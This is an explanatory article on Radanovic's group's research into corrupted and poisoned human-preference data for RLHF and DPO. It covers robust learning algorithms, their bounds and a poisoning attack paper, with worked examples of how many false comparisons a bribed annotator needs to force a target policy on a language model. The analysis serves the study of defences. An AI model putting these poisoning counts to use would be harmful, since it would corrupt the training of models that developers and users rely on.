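# Goran Radanovic on corruption and poisoning in learning from human preferences

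## How can preference data be corrupted, and what has Radanovic's group studied?

Developers often train AI systems on preference data, which consists of pairs of behaviours, or pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled with the one a person preferred. The method spread, especially in training large language models, in large part because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score either of them. It is vulnerable because training fits whatever labels it is given, and the people who provide them can be careless or dishonest.

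Suppose a company pays annotators to compare two answers to the prompt "Explain quantum computing to a five-year-old". One answer likens a quantum computer to magic coins that show heads and tails at once, and the other to a team of superheroes who try every solution together (example from conference slides by Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025). Most annotators prefer the coin answer. One annotator, also paid by a competitor, always reports preferring the superhero answer and reverses a few hundred other comparisons. The company sees only the finished file. How much worse does its model become? How many false comparisons would the competitor have to buy to make the model behave in a particular way?

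Goran Radanovic (also written Radanović) has worked on both questions. After a doctorate at EPFL and a postdoc at Harvard, Radanovic now leads the multi-agent systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, and describes a general interest in "systems with intelligent and self-interested agents". The German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded the group since 2022 under its Emmy Noether programme for early-career researchers. In the summary of the funded project, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the applicants propose "a framework for designing trustworthy and reliable reinforcement learning algorithms", and they treat the ability to deal with adversaries as part of trustworthiness.

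Three papers by Radanovic's group study corrupted preference data. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024, first posted in February) designed algorithms that learn from a partly corrupted dataset and proved limits on how much performance they lose. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (March 2025) studied how many comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen behaviour. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026, posted in March) extended the defence to several agents who share an environment and each have their own preferences. Debmalya Mandal, Andi Nika, Parameswaran Kamalaruban, Adish Singla and Radanovic co-wrote all three papers, and Jonathan Nöther joined them for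 the attack paper.

### From comparisons to a trained model

All three papers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every answer has a reward, a number for how good it is, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the coins have a reward of 2 and the superheroes a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the chance of a vote for the coins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), about 73%. Annotators therefore pick the superheroes 27% of the time even when nobody has corrupted the data. A difference of 3 would raise the chance of a vote for the coins to 95%. The same formula applies to longer behaviours, such as a robot's run through a room, which the papers call trajectories. In that case, the difference is between the total rewards, added up over every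 step.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. The learner begins by fitting a reward model, that is, by searching for the rewards under which the recorded labels are most probable. It then searches for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and here it maximises the expected total of

r(s, a) − β log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)].

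For a language model, s is the prompt, a is the answer, π is the new policy, and μ is the reference policy, meaning the model before preference training. The logarithm grows when π gives an answer more probability than μ did, so a large β keeps the new model close to the old one. With β = 0, the model is optimized for reward alone. A false label enters when the rewards are fitted. The policy is then optimized using those fitted rewards, so nothing in its objective would reveal that the label was false.

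Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It rests on a fact about the objective above: for any policy π that gives every answer some probability, the reward β log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] makes π the optimal choice. DPO puts that expression where the Bradley-Terry formula has the reward, and picks the policy that minimises

−Σ log σ( β log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] − β log [π(a′|s) / μ(a′|s)] ),

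where the sum runs over all comparisons in which a person preferred a to a′. Take β = 0.5 and a policy that doubles the reference policy's probability for the coins and halves it for the superheroes. The implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, about 0.69, and the implied chance of a vote for the coins is 67%. (In the attack paper both fitting problems also carry a small penalty, on large reward parameters for RLHF and on distance from the reference policy's parameters for DPO. DPO appears there only in its usual setting, one prompt and one answer with no further steps.)

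The proofs also need a strong assumption about the reward. Every situation and action has a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · ω. The learner only has to find the weights ω, so fitting the reward model becomes logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists, a problem that statisticians understand well. Because the same weights set the reward of every answer, corruption can spread between topics that share features. For example, a corrupted label on two answers about quantum computing can change the model's answers about tax law.

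Mandal and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that provable offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset with no further collection, is generally impossible without some such restriction. They also assume that transitions from one situation to the next are linear in the features, as does the multi-agent paper. In that later paper, Nika and colleagues add the practical reason that they know of no corruption-robust way to fit rewards outside generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. The attack paper keeps linear rewards and assumes that a random target policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features.

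### Two kinds of attacker

The defence papers and the attack paper grant the attacker different powers.

| | Defence papers (2024, 2026) | Attack paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Changes existing records: labels, features or both | Adds new comparisons and leaves existing ones alone |
| Aim | Anything | One target policy, which the learner must match within a set tolerance |
| Budget | A fraction ε of the dataset, free up to that limit | No limit, but every added comparison costs something |
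| Knowledge | The whole clean dataset | The clean dataset, the environment, the reference policy and the learner |
| What the authors bound | The learner's loss | The number of comparisons that the attacker needs |

The bribed annotator belongs in the middle column. Mandal and colleagues allow labels to be flipped, among other changes, whereas Nika and colleagues leave label-flipping attacks to future work.

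Suppose the file holds 1,000 comparisons of the coins with the superheroes, 731 of them favoring the coins, and nothing else in the data bears on the pair. An attacker who can reverse labels must reverse 232 to put the superheroes ahead. One who can only add comparisons must add 463 false ones, because the true labels remain. The reversals amount to 23% of the dataset and the additions to 32% of the enlarged one. Adding comparisons is thus the weaker attack, and a guarantee against an attacker who replaces records also holds against one who adds them, provided the additions are counted as a share of the final dataset.

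In other respects, the attack paper assumes a powerful attacker. Besides the knowledge in the table, Nika and colleagues give it what they call synthesis capability, meaning that, given a prompt and an answer, it can find a second answer whose features differ from the first by any amount in any direction. An annotator who labels pairs picked by the company cannot do this, and would presumably need more false labels to get the same result. Nika and colleagues deliberately assume a strong attacker because they study attacks from the attacker's viewpoint to find out which settings resist them and to design defences. They also consider an extreme case in which no clean data exists and the attacker writes the entire dataset.

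Mandal and colleagues call the assumption in their defence paper the "Huber contamination model", after the statistician Peter Huber, but their definition allows stronger corruption than Huber's. In Huber's model, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines it, each record comes from the clean source with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from an arbitrary source of errors, so nobody chooses which records to corrupt after seeing the data. Mandal and colleagues let the attacker inspect the finished dataset and then rewrite up to εN of its N records, which the textbook calls strong contamination. Lecture notes from MIT also treat the two names as synonyms. The 2026 defence paper uses the same attack model, calls it "strong contamination", and requires ε to be below one half. Above that point the problem can't be solved in general, because the false records can outnumber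 the true ones and an attacker can make any two clean sources look alike.

How much does the difference matter? Go back to the 1,000 comparisons and give each kind of corruption a budget of 10%:

- Careless annotators who reverse a random tenth of the labels leave about 685 votes for the coins. Refitted to those votes, the difference in reward falls from 1 to 0.78.
- A Huber-style source of errors that always votes for the superheroes wastes part of its budget on records that already favoured them. It leaves about 658 votes and a difference of 0.65.
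- An attacker who reads the labels and reverses 100 votes for the coins leaves 631, and the difference drops to 0.54.

So the guarantee in the 2024 paper is stronger than its label suggests. However, the attacker in this example gains mostly from choosing which records to overwrite. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) examines the subtler question of how much an attacker gains from seeing the actual sample, beyond knowing the source it came from. It gives a toy example in which seeing the sample is decisive, where a procedure accepts a series of coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An attacker who can only bias the coin slightly beforehand barely affects the result for a long series, but one who sees the tosses can force acceptance by altering at most 50 of them.

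Blanc and colleagues proved that when an algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages, an attacker who sees the sample can do about as much harm as one who does not. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) shows more generally that if an algorithm withstands attackers who cannot see the sample, subsampling makes it withstand those who can as well. Subsampling means gathering more data than the algorithm needs and running the algorithm on a random part of it, so that the attacker cannot know which records will be used. This helps less in the setting of Radanovic and colleagues, because an offline learner cannot gather more data and can only discard some of what it has.

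### Lies and honest disagreement

Mandal and colleagues name two sources of bad preference data, malicious manipulation and the subjectivity of crowd-sourced judgement, and cover both with the same bound, ε, on the share of bad records. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, which proposes a different method for fitting rewards to unreliable labels, lists personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training as other causes. Treating these causes together does not weaken a worst-case theorem, because a proof that holds against deliberate manipulation also holds against annotators' mistakes, as long as the share of bad records stays within ε.

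It does hide a choice about whose judgement counts. The Bradley-Terry model already expects 27% of votes to go to the superheroes, and that dissent uses up none of ε. But imagine that a tenth of the annotators teach small children and reliably prefer the superheroes, because they have watched the coin explanation fail. Their labels are honest and follow a different reward. A model with a single reward function has no place for them except among the corrupted records. The suboptimality gap, the expected reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one, then measures loss by the majority's standard, and a learner that throws out the teachers' votes does well by it. (The 2026 paper does allow several reward functions, but they belong to agents who act in a shared environment. It gives each agent one true reward, so annotators who disagree on that agent's behalf would pose the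 same problem again.)

An auditor who sees a vote for the superheroes cannot tell whether it came from the bribed annotator or the teacher. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that people often give such feedback anonymously, and that there is no gold standard to check it against because preferences are subjective. Yet the algorithms of Mandal and colleagues take ε as an input, so whoever runs them has to decide beforehand what fraction of the data to treat as corrupted.

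## How well can a learner do when part of its preference data is corrupted?

Given a chosen value of ε, the method of Mandal and colleagues first splits the dataset at random into two halves, one for estimating the rewards and one for finding a policy. To find the policy, it uses an existing algorithm for corrupted offline data as a subroutine. Most of the paper's new work is on how to estimate the rewards from partly false comparisons and what to do when the estimate may be far off.

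### Fitting rewards to the most plausible records

Ordinary logistic regression fits the reward weights ω to every record, whereas trimmed maximum likelihood may leave some out. It looks for the weights ω and the subset S of (1 − ε)N records that together maximise

Σ log σ(oₙ ω · xₙ), summed over the records n in S,

where xₙ is the difference between the feature lists of the two behaviours in record n, and oₙ is +1 or −1 depending on which one the annotator preferred. The hope is that false labels are improbable under the true weights and therefore drop out.

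Trying every subset would take far too long, so the algorithm keeps the (1 − ε)N records that are most probable under its current weights, refits the weights to those records, and repeats until a round improves the average log-likelihood by less than ε². It may stop short of the best solution, but the proof only requires a point where small changes to the weights no longer improve the likelihood much.

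In an example with 100 comparisons of the same two answers, 80 favour the coins. If the answers differ by 1 in a single feature, the fitted weight is ln(80/20) = 1.39. In this example, that is also the true weight, and the learner sets ε to 10%, so it trims ten records.

| What happens to the data | Votes | Ordinary fit | Votes after trimming | Trimmed fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker flips ten votes for the coins | 70–30 | 0.85 | 70–20 | 1.25 |
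| An attacker flips ten votes for the superheroes | 90–10 | 2.20 | 90–0 | The largest weight allowed |
| Nothing | 80–20 | 1.39 | 80–10 | 2.08 |

Trimming repairs most of the damage in the first case but worsens it in the second, where it removes the last ten dissenting votes. Once the votes are unanimous, a larger weight always fits them better. The third case is perhaps the most awkward because it involves no attack. A fifth of its votes are honest dissent, and trimming discards half of that dissent.

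So the guarantee is of a different kind. It limits the error as ε shrinks, whatever the attacker does, and it doesn't imply that trimming beats an ordinary fit. With ε = 1% and a single flipped vote, the worst error in this example is 0.12 with trimming and 0.06 without. (The method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* discards nothing. It gives every label its own error term and penalises these terms so that most of them stay at zero.)

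An attacker who can also rewrite features can defeat the alternation. Suppose that a handful of false records have very long feature vectors, in a direction in which clean behaviours hardly differ. They pull the first fit towards themselves, their labels then look probable, and the algorithm keeps them and drops honest records instead. Alternation alone thus protects only against false labels, and in the July 2026 version of their paper Mandal and colleagues put two steps before it:

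- Whitening estimates how much the feature differences vary in each direction, using an estimator that tolerates corruption, and rescales them so that clean records vary about equally in all directions.
- Filtering removes records until those that remain are "stable", which means that dropping any further share ε of them would barely change their mean or their spread in any direction.

### When the data covers every direction

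How close the fitted weights come to the true ones depends on coverage. The strongest of the paper's three conditions, uniform coverage, requires the compared behaviours to differ in every direction of feature space. For every unit vector v, the average of (v · x)² over clean comparisons must be at least ξL, where L is the maximum length of a behaviour's feature vector and ξ is a positive constant. (The subroutine needs a similar condition on the sum of the two feature lists.)

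The estimate then lands near the true weights, and the learner can simply trust it. One call to the subroutine is enough. Mandal and colleagues use R-LSVI, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues from 2022 that works backwards from the last step and estimates future reward by a regression that tolerates corrupted records. For behaviours of H steps and d features, the suboptimality gap is at most of the order of

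[(H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ] · ε · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The exponential grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so the paper describes the bound as nearly linear in ε and writes it as ε^(1−o(1)).

The exponential is still large. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1%, the factor ε · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))) is about 1.02, a hundred times ε itself. At ε = 0.1% it is 0.15. (These figures, and those in the next two paragraphs, are calculated from the theorem and do not appear in the paper.) The e^(2L) term arises because the logistic curve flattens out when one answer is much better than the other, which makes it hard to infer the exact difference from the labels. For longer behaviours L can be as large as √H, so with ten steps e^(2L) can exceed 500.

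The coverage constant ξ further limits how much corruption the theorem allows as the number of features, d, grows. In a one-step problem with features of length at most 1, two feature lists differ by at most 2. The average squared differences along d perpendicular directions therefore sum to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d, and ξ cannot exceed that. Because the theorem also requires ξ ≥ 5ε, the corrupted fraction ε can be at most 0.8/d. With 80 features, the theorem allows at most 1% corruption. With 4,096, a common width for the internal vectors of a language model, it allows at most about 0.02%.

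Even where the theorem applies, its bound may be too loose to guarantee anything. Rewards in the one-step problem lie between −√d and √d, so the worst possible policy loses at most 2√d. At ε = 1%, the part of the bound due to reward estimation is 2√d × 1.02/ξ, times an unspecified constant. With more than four features, ξ is below 1, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the constant is small. The algorithm may still work well at that level of corruption, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does. For offline learning more generally, Tran, Nika and colleagues prove guarantees in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* that remain meaningful with very many features when the problem is sparse, meaning that only a few of the features matter.

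It is also unclear how much the trimming contributes under uniform coverage. A record's contribution to the gradient of the logistic loss is never longer than its feature vector. If the learner discards every record whose features are longer than the known maximum and then runs ordinary logistic regression, replacing a share ε of the records changes the average gradient by at most a constant times ε. Uniform coverage makes the likelihood curved enough that the resulting error in the weights is at most a constant times ε/ξ. By this argument, which is not in the paper, the error of an untrimmed fit also grows at most linearly in ε. Whitening, filtering and trimming should matter more where features have no known maximum length.

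### When the data covers only some behaviour

Uniform coverage is a strong assumption. Suppose annotators compare an answer about coins with one about superheroes many times but never see a third answer, about robots. Almost any reward for the robot answer would then fit the data, so a learner that relies on its single best estimate might choose that answer without any evidence for it.

For such cases Mandal and colleagues build a confidence set around the estimate. It contains all weights, up to a maximum length of √(Hd), whose average log-likelihood on the data falls short of the estimate's by at most

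ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ).

With high probability, the set contains the true weights. The second term accounts for chance and shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term accounts for corruption and does not shrink, so adding more equally corrupted data cannot narrow the set to a point.

The learner then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a fixed baseline policy across all the weights in the set. It needs a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If the superheroes are the baseline, the learner picks the coins, which beat the superheroes under every reward in the set, and avoids the robots, which might be terrible.

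The coverage condition can now be weaker, requiring only a low relative condition number. This means that, in every direction, comparisons between the best policy and the policy that produced the data vary at most α times as much as the comparisons in the data. The data need not cover the robots, provided they are not the best answer.

The algorithm finds the cautious policy by searching over weights rather than directly over policies. For any weights ω, the subroutine returns a good policy and an estimate of V\*(ω), the value of the best policy. Because V\* is convex, the algorithm can descend step by step to the weights in the set under which the best policy gains least over the baseline. It then averages the weights it has visited and returns the subroutine's policy for that average.

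Descent requires slopes, but R-LSVI supplies only values ("zero-order" access), so the algorithm has to estimate each slope from the values at nearby points. If every value may be off by f and the points are a distance s apart, the slope may be off by 2f/s. Moving the points further apart reduces this error but blurs the function, which adds an error proportional to s. The total error is smallest when s is near √f, which leaves a final error near √f. Under this condition, R-LSVI's error f is of order √ε, so the final error is of order ε^(1/4).

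A policy's expected reward is its expected features multiplied by ω, so the slope of V\* at ω is the expected feature list of the best policy for ω. A subroutine that returns this list ("first-order" access) avoids dividing by a small distance, so the final error stays near f, at √ε. Mandal and colleagues built such a subroutine by writing the reinforcement learning problem as a linear program, solving it by gradient steps, and replacing the averages in those steps with averages that tolerate corruption.

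This result requires a third condition, a bounded generalized coverage ratio. Let m be the best policy's expected feature vector, and Σ the matrix of second moments of the summed features in the data. The condition is mᵀΣ⁻²m < ν for some constant ν. Because Σ enters as an inverse square, the condition is hard to meet when the best policy uses features that rarely appear in the data. The √ε result also assumes a low relative condition number.

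| Condition on the clean data | Order of the bound | Power of ε at ε = 1% | To halve it, ε must fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | [(H³ + √(Hd))/ξ] ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 | About a half |
| Low relative condition number | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) | 0.32 | A sixteenth |
| Low relative condition number and bounded generalized coverage ratio | νH²d^(3/2)√ε | 0.10 | A quarter |

(The constant κ is large when some comparisons are nearly one-sided. The last two columns treat ε^(1/4) as the dominant term in the second row.)

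The figure of 0.01 makes uniform coverage look better than it is, because it omits the factor exp(√log(1/ε)), the part of the exponential that depends on ε. Including that factor gives 0.09, hardly better than the 0.10 of the √ε bound. The advantage becomes clear only with much cleaner data. At ε = 0.01%, the figures are 0.002 for uniform coverage and 0.01 for the √ε bound.

Using gradients also takes far less work. For one step, ten features and ε = 1%, the zero-order method needs on the order of d⁵/ε³ = 10¹¹ calls to its subroutine, and the theorem requires as many comparisons. The first-order method needs roughly 1/(εν) calls, which is 100 if ν = 1, though it still needs about 10⁸ comparisons. The ε^(1/4) rate may well be a product of the method. In ordinary offline learning, where the data records rewards directly, a low relative condition number is enough to get a √ε rate.

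The proof of both weaker-coverage bounds appears to have a gap. The algorithm returns a policy that is optimal for the weights under which the best policy gains least, but that policy need not do well under the other weights in the confidence set. In the example, the descent can end at weights that rate the robots and the coins equally. The robots are then an optimal choice for those weights, so the subroutine may return them, however bad they really are. The paper rules this out by treating the minimum of a sum as at most the sum of the minimums, when in general it is at least that sum.

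Returning a random mixture of the policies found during the descent, a standard technique for such problems, would probably close the gap, at least for the first-order method. A subroutine that itself avoids uncovered behaviour might also help in practice. As the proof stands, though, the bound under uniform coverage is better supported than the other two because it doesn't use the step with the gap.

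Experiments could show how the algorithms behave where the bounds are too loose to be informative. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world in their conclusion, but they don't describe the set-up or give any results in the paper or its appendices.

### Several agents with preferences of their own

In the 2026 paper by Nika and colleagues, each record contains two joint behaviours and n labels, one for each of n agents. A record counts as one corrupted record even if all n of its labels are false.

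With several agents there is generally no single best policy, because what is good for one depends on what the others do. Imagine two self-driving cars that meet at a bridge with room for one. If car A goes first, car B does best to wait, and the other way round. Either arrangement is a Nash equilibrium: no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The learner's loss is therefore the Nash gap, the total that the agents could gain by such one-sided changes,

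Gap(π) = Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ],

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the others. A gap of zero means an equilibrium, which can still be a poor outcome. Both arrangements at the bridge have a gap of zero, even if car B is an ambulance.

Covering the best policy was enough for one agent, but with several agents the data must cover more than an equilibrium. Suppose every recorded run shows car A crossing while car B waits. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what would happen if B drove on, and the data would be the same whether B would crash or squeeze past. Nika and colleagues therefore assume unilateral coverage, meaning that the data covers an equilibrium and every policy that a single agent could switch to while the others keep theirs. The data need not cover cases in which both cars depart from the equilibrium at once.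 Earlier work had shown that some coverage of this kind is necessary for any meaningful guarantee, even with clean data.

The algorithm fits each agent's rewards by trimmed maximum likelihood and builds a confidence set for each, as before. Under uniform coverage, the Nash gap is nearly linear in ε and proportional to n, with the same requirement that ξ be at least 5ε. Under unilateral coverage, the learner again has to search the confidence sets for unfavourable rewards. The linear-programming method that achieves √ε in the single-agent case is not available here, because nobody has worked it out for games of this kind.

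In the linear setting that Nika and colleagues study, the gradient of the Nash gap at an equilibrium is a difference between average features. They approximate it with the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data, which they estimate in a way that tolerates corruption. The approximation is biased, but they prove that it is accurate enough for a bound that grows as n√ε, plus terms that vanish with more data and more gradient steps.

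Once it has the rewards, the algorithm considers each joint policy and compares an optimistic estimate of what each agent could get by deviating with a pessimistic estimate of what that agent gets by following the policy. It returns the joint policy with the smallest total difference. This requires checking every joint policy, which is infeasible for all but tiny problems. Computing Nash equilibria is believed to be intractable in general, even when the rewards are known.

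So the paper's last algorithm computes a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, like a traffic light at the bridge, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Simple learning rules find such equilibria. The paper uses Optimistic Hedge, in which each agent repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have served it better so far. Running it for T rounds at each step of the game adds only a term of order Hn²/T to the √ε bound.

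The running time becomes quasi-polynomial, which is much faster than exponential but still slow. It includes a term of about (Nd)^log(1/ε), for N records and d features. With 10,000 records, ten features and ε = 1%, that is around 10²³ steps, ignoring constant factors. The term comes from the corruption-tolerant estimate of how features vary, and the July 2026 version of the single-agent paper uses the same estimator for whitening.

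Nika and colleagues point out that whether anyone can improve on √ε under weak coverage is an open question. The known lower bounds are linear in ε and come from problems with uniform coverage, so at ε = 1% the unavoidable loss could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

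## How many false comparisons does an attacker need to impose a chosen policy?

In their attack paper, Nika and colleagues look for the smallest set of comparisons to add to the clean data so that the trained policy falls within the attacker's tolerance of the target policy. To measure the distance between the two policies, they add up the absolute differences in probability over all answers and average over prompts. If the target policy picks the superheroes 90% of the time and the trained policy picks them 85%, with the coins as the only alternative, the distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

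RLHF fits the rewards before it chooses a policy, so the question is easier to answer by working backwards from the target policy. The first step is to find reward weights that would make the learner choose that policy, and the second is to work out how many false comparisons it takes to make the learner fit those weights.

### Rewards that produce the target policy

Part of the answer comes from earlier work on attackers who tamper with the environment. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change an agent's rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. The attacker wants the target policy to beat every other deterministic policy by a fixed margin, while changing the environment as little as possible.

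Checking every rival policy is impractical even in small problems. A robot with ten positions and four possible moves in each has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single situation. The robot's target policy has only 10 × 3 = 30 neighbours. This is enough because, roughly speaking, if any other policy did better than the target, changing the target's move in some single position would also improve it.

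Nika and colleagues reuse this test for unregularised RLHF, where β = 0. Expected reward is linear in the weights ω, so each neighbour gives one linear inequality:

(average features of the target − average features of the neighbour) · ω ≥ margin.

The weights that satisfy all of these inequalities form a region with flat sides, and the attack succeeds if the fitted weights are inside it.

When β > 0, the optimal policy is stochastic, so the attacker has to get the probabilities right as well as the ranking. For a single prompt and answer, it can aim for DPO's implied reward, β log [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)], where π is the target policy.

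### An attacker who writes the whole dataset

Suppose there is no clean data and the attacker submits n identical comparisons. Let x be the feature list of the answer marked as preferred minus that of the other answer. The learner then picks the weights ω that minimise

n log(1 + e^(−ω·x)) + (λ/2)‖ω‖²,

where ‖ω‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. At the minimum the slope is zero, which means

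λω = n x / (1 + e^(ω·x)).

Multiply both sides by ω, and write u = ω·x for the difference in reward that the finished model assigns to the pair:

λ‖ω‖² = n · u / (1 + e^u).

The target fixes the left side. The attacker controls u through the choice of answers, but u/(1 + e^u) never exceeds 0.2785, a peak that it reaches at u ≈ 1.28. Therefore

n ≥ λ‖ω‖² / 0.2785.

This many comparisons, rounded up to a whole number, is also enough, because the attacker can choose x as the multiple of ω that makes the equation hold. Ji Liu and Xiaojin Zhu published this result in 2016, in work on teaching linear learners. With λ = 0.1, the attacker needs nine comparisons for weights of length 5 and 36 for weights of length 10.

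The peak exists because 1/(1 + e^u) is the probability that the finished model assigns to the opposite label. A comparison has little effect on the weights if its two answers hardly differ, or if they differ so much that the model predicts the label with near certainty. The most efficient false comparison lies in between, where the finished model assigns its label a probability of about 78%. Mixing different comparisons doesn't lower the count, since each one still contributes at most 0.2785.

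So only the penalty resists this attacker. If λ were 0.001 in the last example, a single comparison would be enough.

Under unregularised RLHF, one comparison is enough whatever the penalty. Halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the attacker can aim for weights as short as it likes. The paper's bound for this case is

margin² · λSA / (0.2785 σ²), rounded up,

where S and A are the numbers of situations and actions. The constant σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of feature differences between the target and its neighbours, and it is small when the features barely tell some of them apart. A learner that optimises exactly will follow the target for any positive margin, so the attacker can shrink the margin until the bound falls to one. Nika and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formula. A larger margin would matter if the learner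 optimised only approximately.

### What clean data changes

Honest comparisons pull the weights back towards the honest answer, and the attacker has to outweigh them. Let g be the slope of the learner's loss on the N clean comparisons, measured at the weights the attacker wants. The paper puts the number of false comparisons at |ω·g| / 0.2785, rounded up. For unregularised RLHF it bounds this by

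((2N + λ) / 0.2785) · (q² + ‖ω̄‖q), with q = margin · √(SA) / σ,

where ω̄ stands for the weights that the clean data alone would produce. The bound grows in proportion to N, so the attacker's cost is better read as a fraction of the dataset than as a fixed count. The cost is zero if ω̄ already lies in the target region, since an attacker need not pay for what honest annotators have already taught.

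In the earlier example, 731 of 1,000 honest votes favored the coins, and an attacker adding votes on the same pair needed 463 to reverse the majority. With 10,000 honest votes split in the same proportions, the attacker would need 4,621, about the same share of the enlarged dataset.

An attacker who can design its own pairs needs fewer false votes. At the tipping point, where both answers have equal reward, each vote pulls on the weights with half the feature difference between its two answers. If the coins and the superheroes differ by 1, the honest majority pulls with a net force of (731 − 269)/2 = 231. A false vote on a pair that differs by 2 pulls with a force of 1, so 232 such votes are enough. A single false vote on a pair that differs by 500 would also be enough.

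The paper's assumptions are in tension over whether such a pair can exist. The paper limits each answer's features to length 1, so the features of two answers can differ by at most 2, but it also lets the attacker create a pair with any difference. Nika and colleagues reconcile these assumptions with a condition that, for single answers, requires the target weights to have a length of at least 0.64.

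The formula can still be wrong under that condition. If the clean data pulls at right angles to the target weights, then ω·g is zero and the formula says the attacker needs no false comparisons, but the clean data would still move the weights away from the target. To hold them there, the false comparisons must cancel all of g. Each can contribute a pull of at most 2, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/2 of them. This corrected minimum, which is not in the paper, also grows with N as long as the clean data conflicts with the target.

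With β > 0, the attacker must also create a reward difference of the right size. Suppose the reference policy picks the coins and the superheroes equally often, and the attacker wants the superheroes picked 73% of the time. The superheroes' reward must then exceed the coins' by β. A larger β ties the learner more strongly to its reference policy, so the attacker needs more false comparisons. Against the same 1,000 honest votes, with pairs that differ by at most 2, the attacker needs 285 if β = 0.1 and 1,660 if β = 1. These figures come from solving the learner's equation directly. The paper's simplest upper bound gives about 720 and 7,200.

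### Is DPO harder to attack than RLHF?

For DPO the attacker works with the policy's parameters θ directly. Let Δ be the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference policy, and let ρ be how far the trained parameters may miss the target. Without clean data, the same argument as before gives a count of

λ(Δ − ρ)² / 0.2785,

which the paper rounds up to an even number. The formula serves as both an upper and a lower bound, but with different values of ρ. The upper bound needs a radius so small that every policy inside it is within the attacker's tolerance, and the lower bound needs one large enough to contain every policy within tolerance. The two meet only when the tolerance is negligible.

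Clean data pushes them far apart. With negligible tolerance, the upper bound becomes

((βN + λ) / 0.2785) · ‖θ̄ − θ†‖ · (3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_μ‖),

where θ† belongs to the target policy, θ_μ to the reference policy and θ̄ to the policy that the clean data alone would produce. The lower bound is the earlier count minus N, because in the attacker's best case the honest data happens to consist of comparisons that it would have added anyway. For the 1,000 votes with β = λ = 0.1, the bounds allow anything from zero to about 11,300 false comparisons. Solving the equation directly gives 286.

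Nika and colleagues then divide their lower bound for DPO by an upper bound for RLHF. For single answers, they prove that DPO needs at least κ times as many false comparisons as RLHF, where

κ = [λ(Δ − ρ)² / 0.2785 − N] / [(λ‖ω‖² + 2N‖ω‖) / 0.2785],

with the denominator rounded up. Since Δ appears in the numerator, they conclude that the farther the target lies from the reference policy, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference, relative to RLHF.

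The formulas themselves allow a test of this conclusion. Let rewards and policies share the same features, with λ = 0.1, Δ = 10, negligible tolerance and no clean data:

| β | False comparisons needed against DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 1 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 36 | 144 |

This calculation is not in the paper. DPO looks far more robust at β = 0.1, equally robust at β = 1, and less robust at β = 2.

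The gap in the table comes from using the same λ in two parameter spaces. With shared features, RLHF and DPO solve the same regression and differ only in their penalties. Reward weights ω lead RLHF to the policy parameters θ_μ + ω/β, and DPO fits β(θ − θ_μ), which corresponds to ω, to the labels. RLHF penalises λ‖ω‖², while DPO penalises λ‖θ − θ_μ‖², which equals λ‖ω‖²/β². At β = 0.1, the same λ gives DPO a penalty a hundred times as strong. The gap would disappear if DPO's λ were β² times that of RLHF.

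The difference between RLHF and DPO also nearly disappears when there is enough honest data to outweigh the penalty. In the example with 1,000 votes and β = λ = 0.1, the attacker needs 285 false comparisons against RLHF and 286 against DPO.

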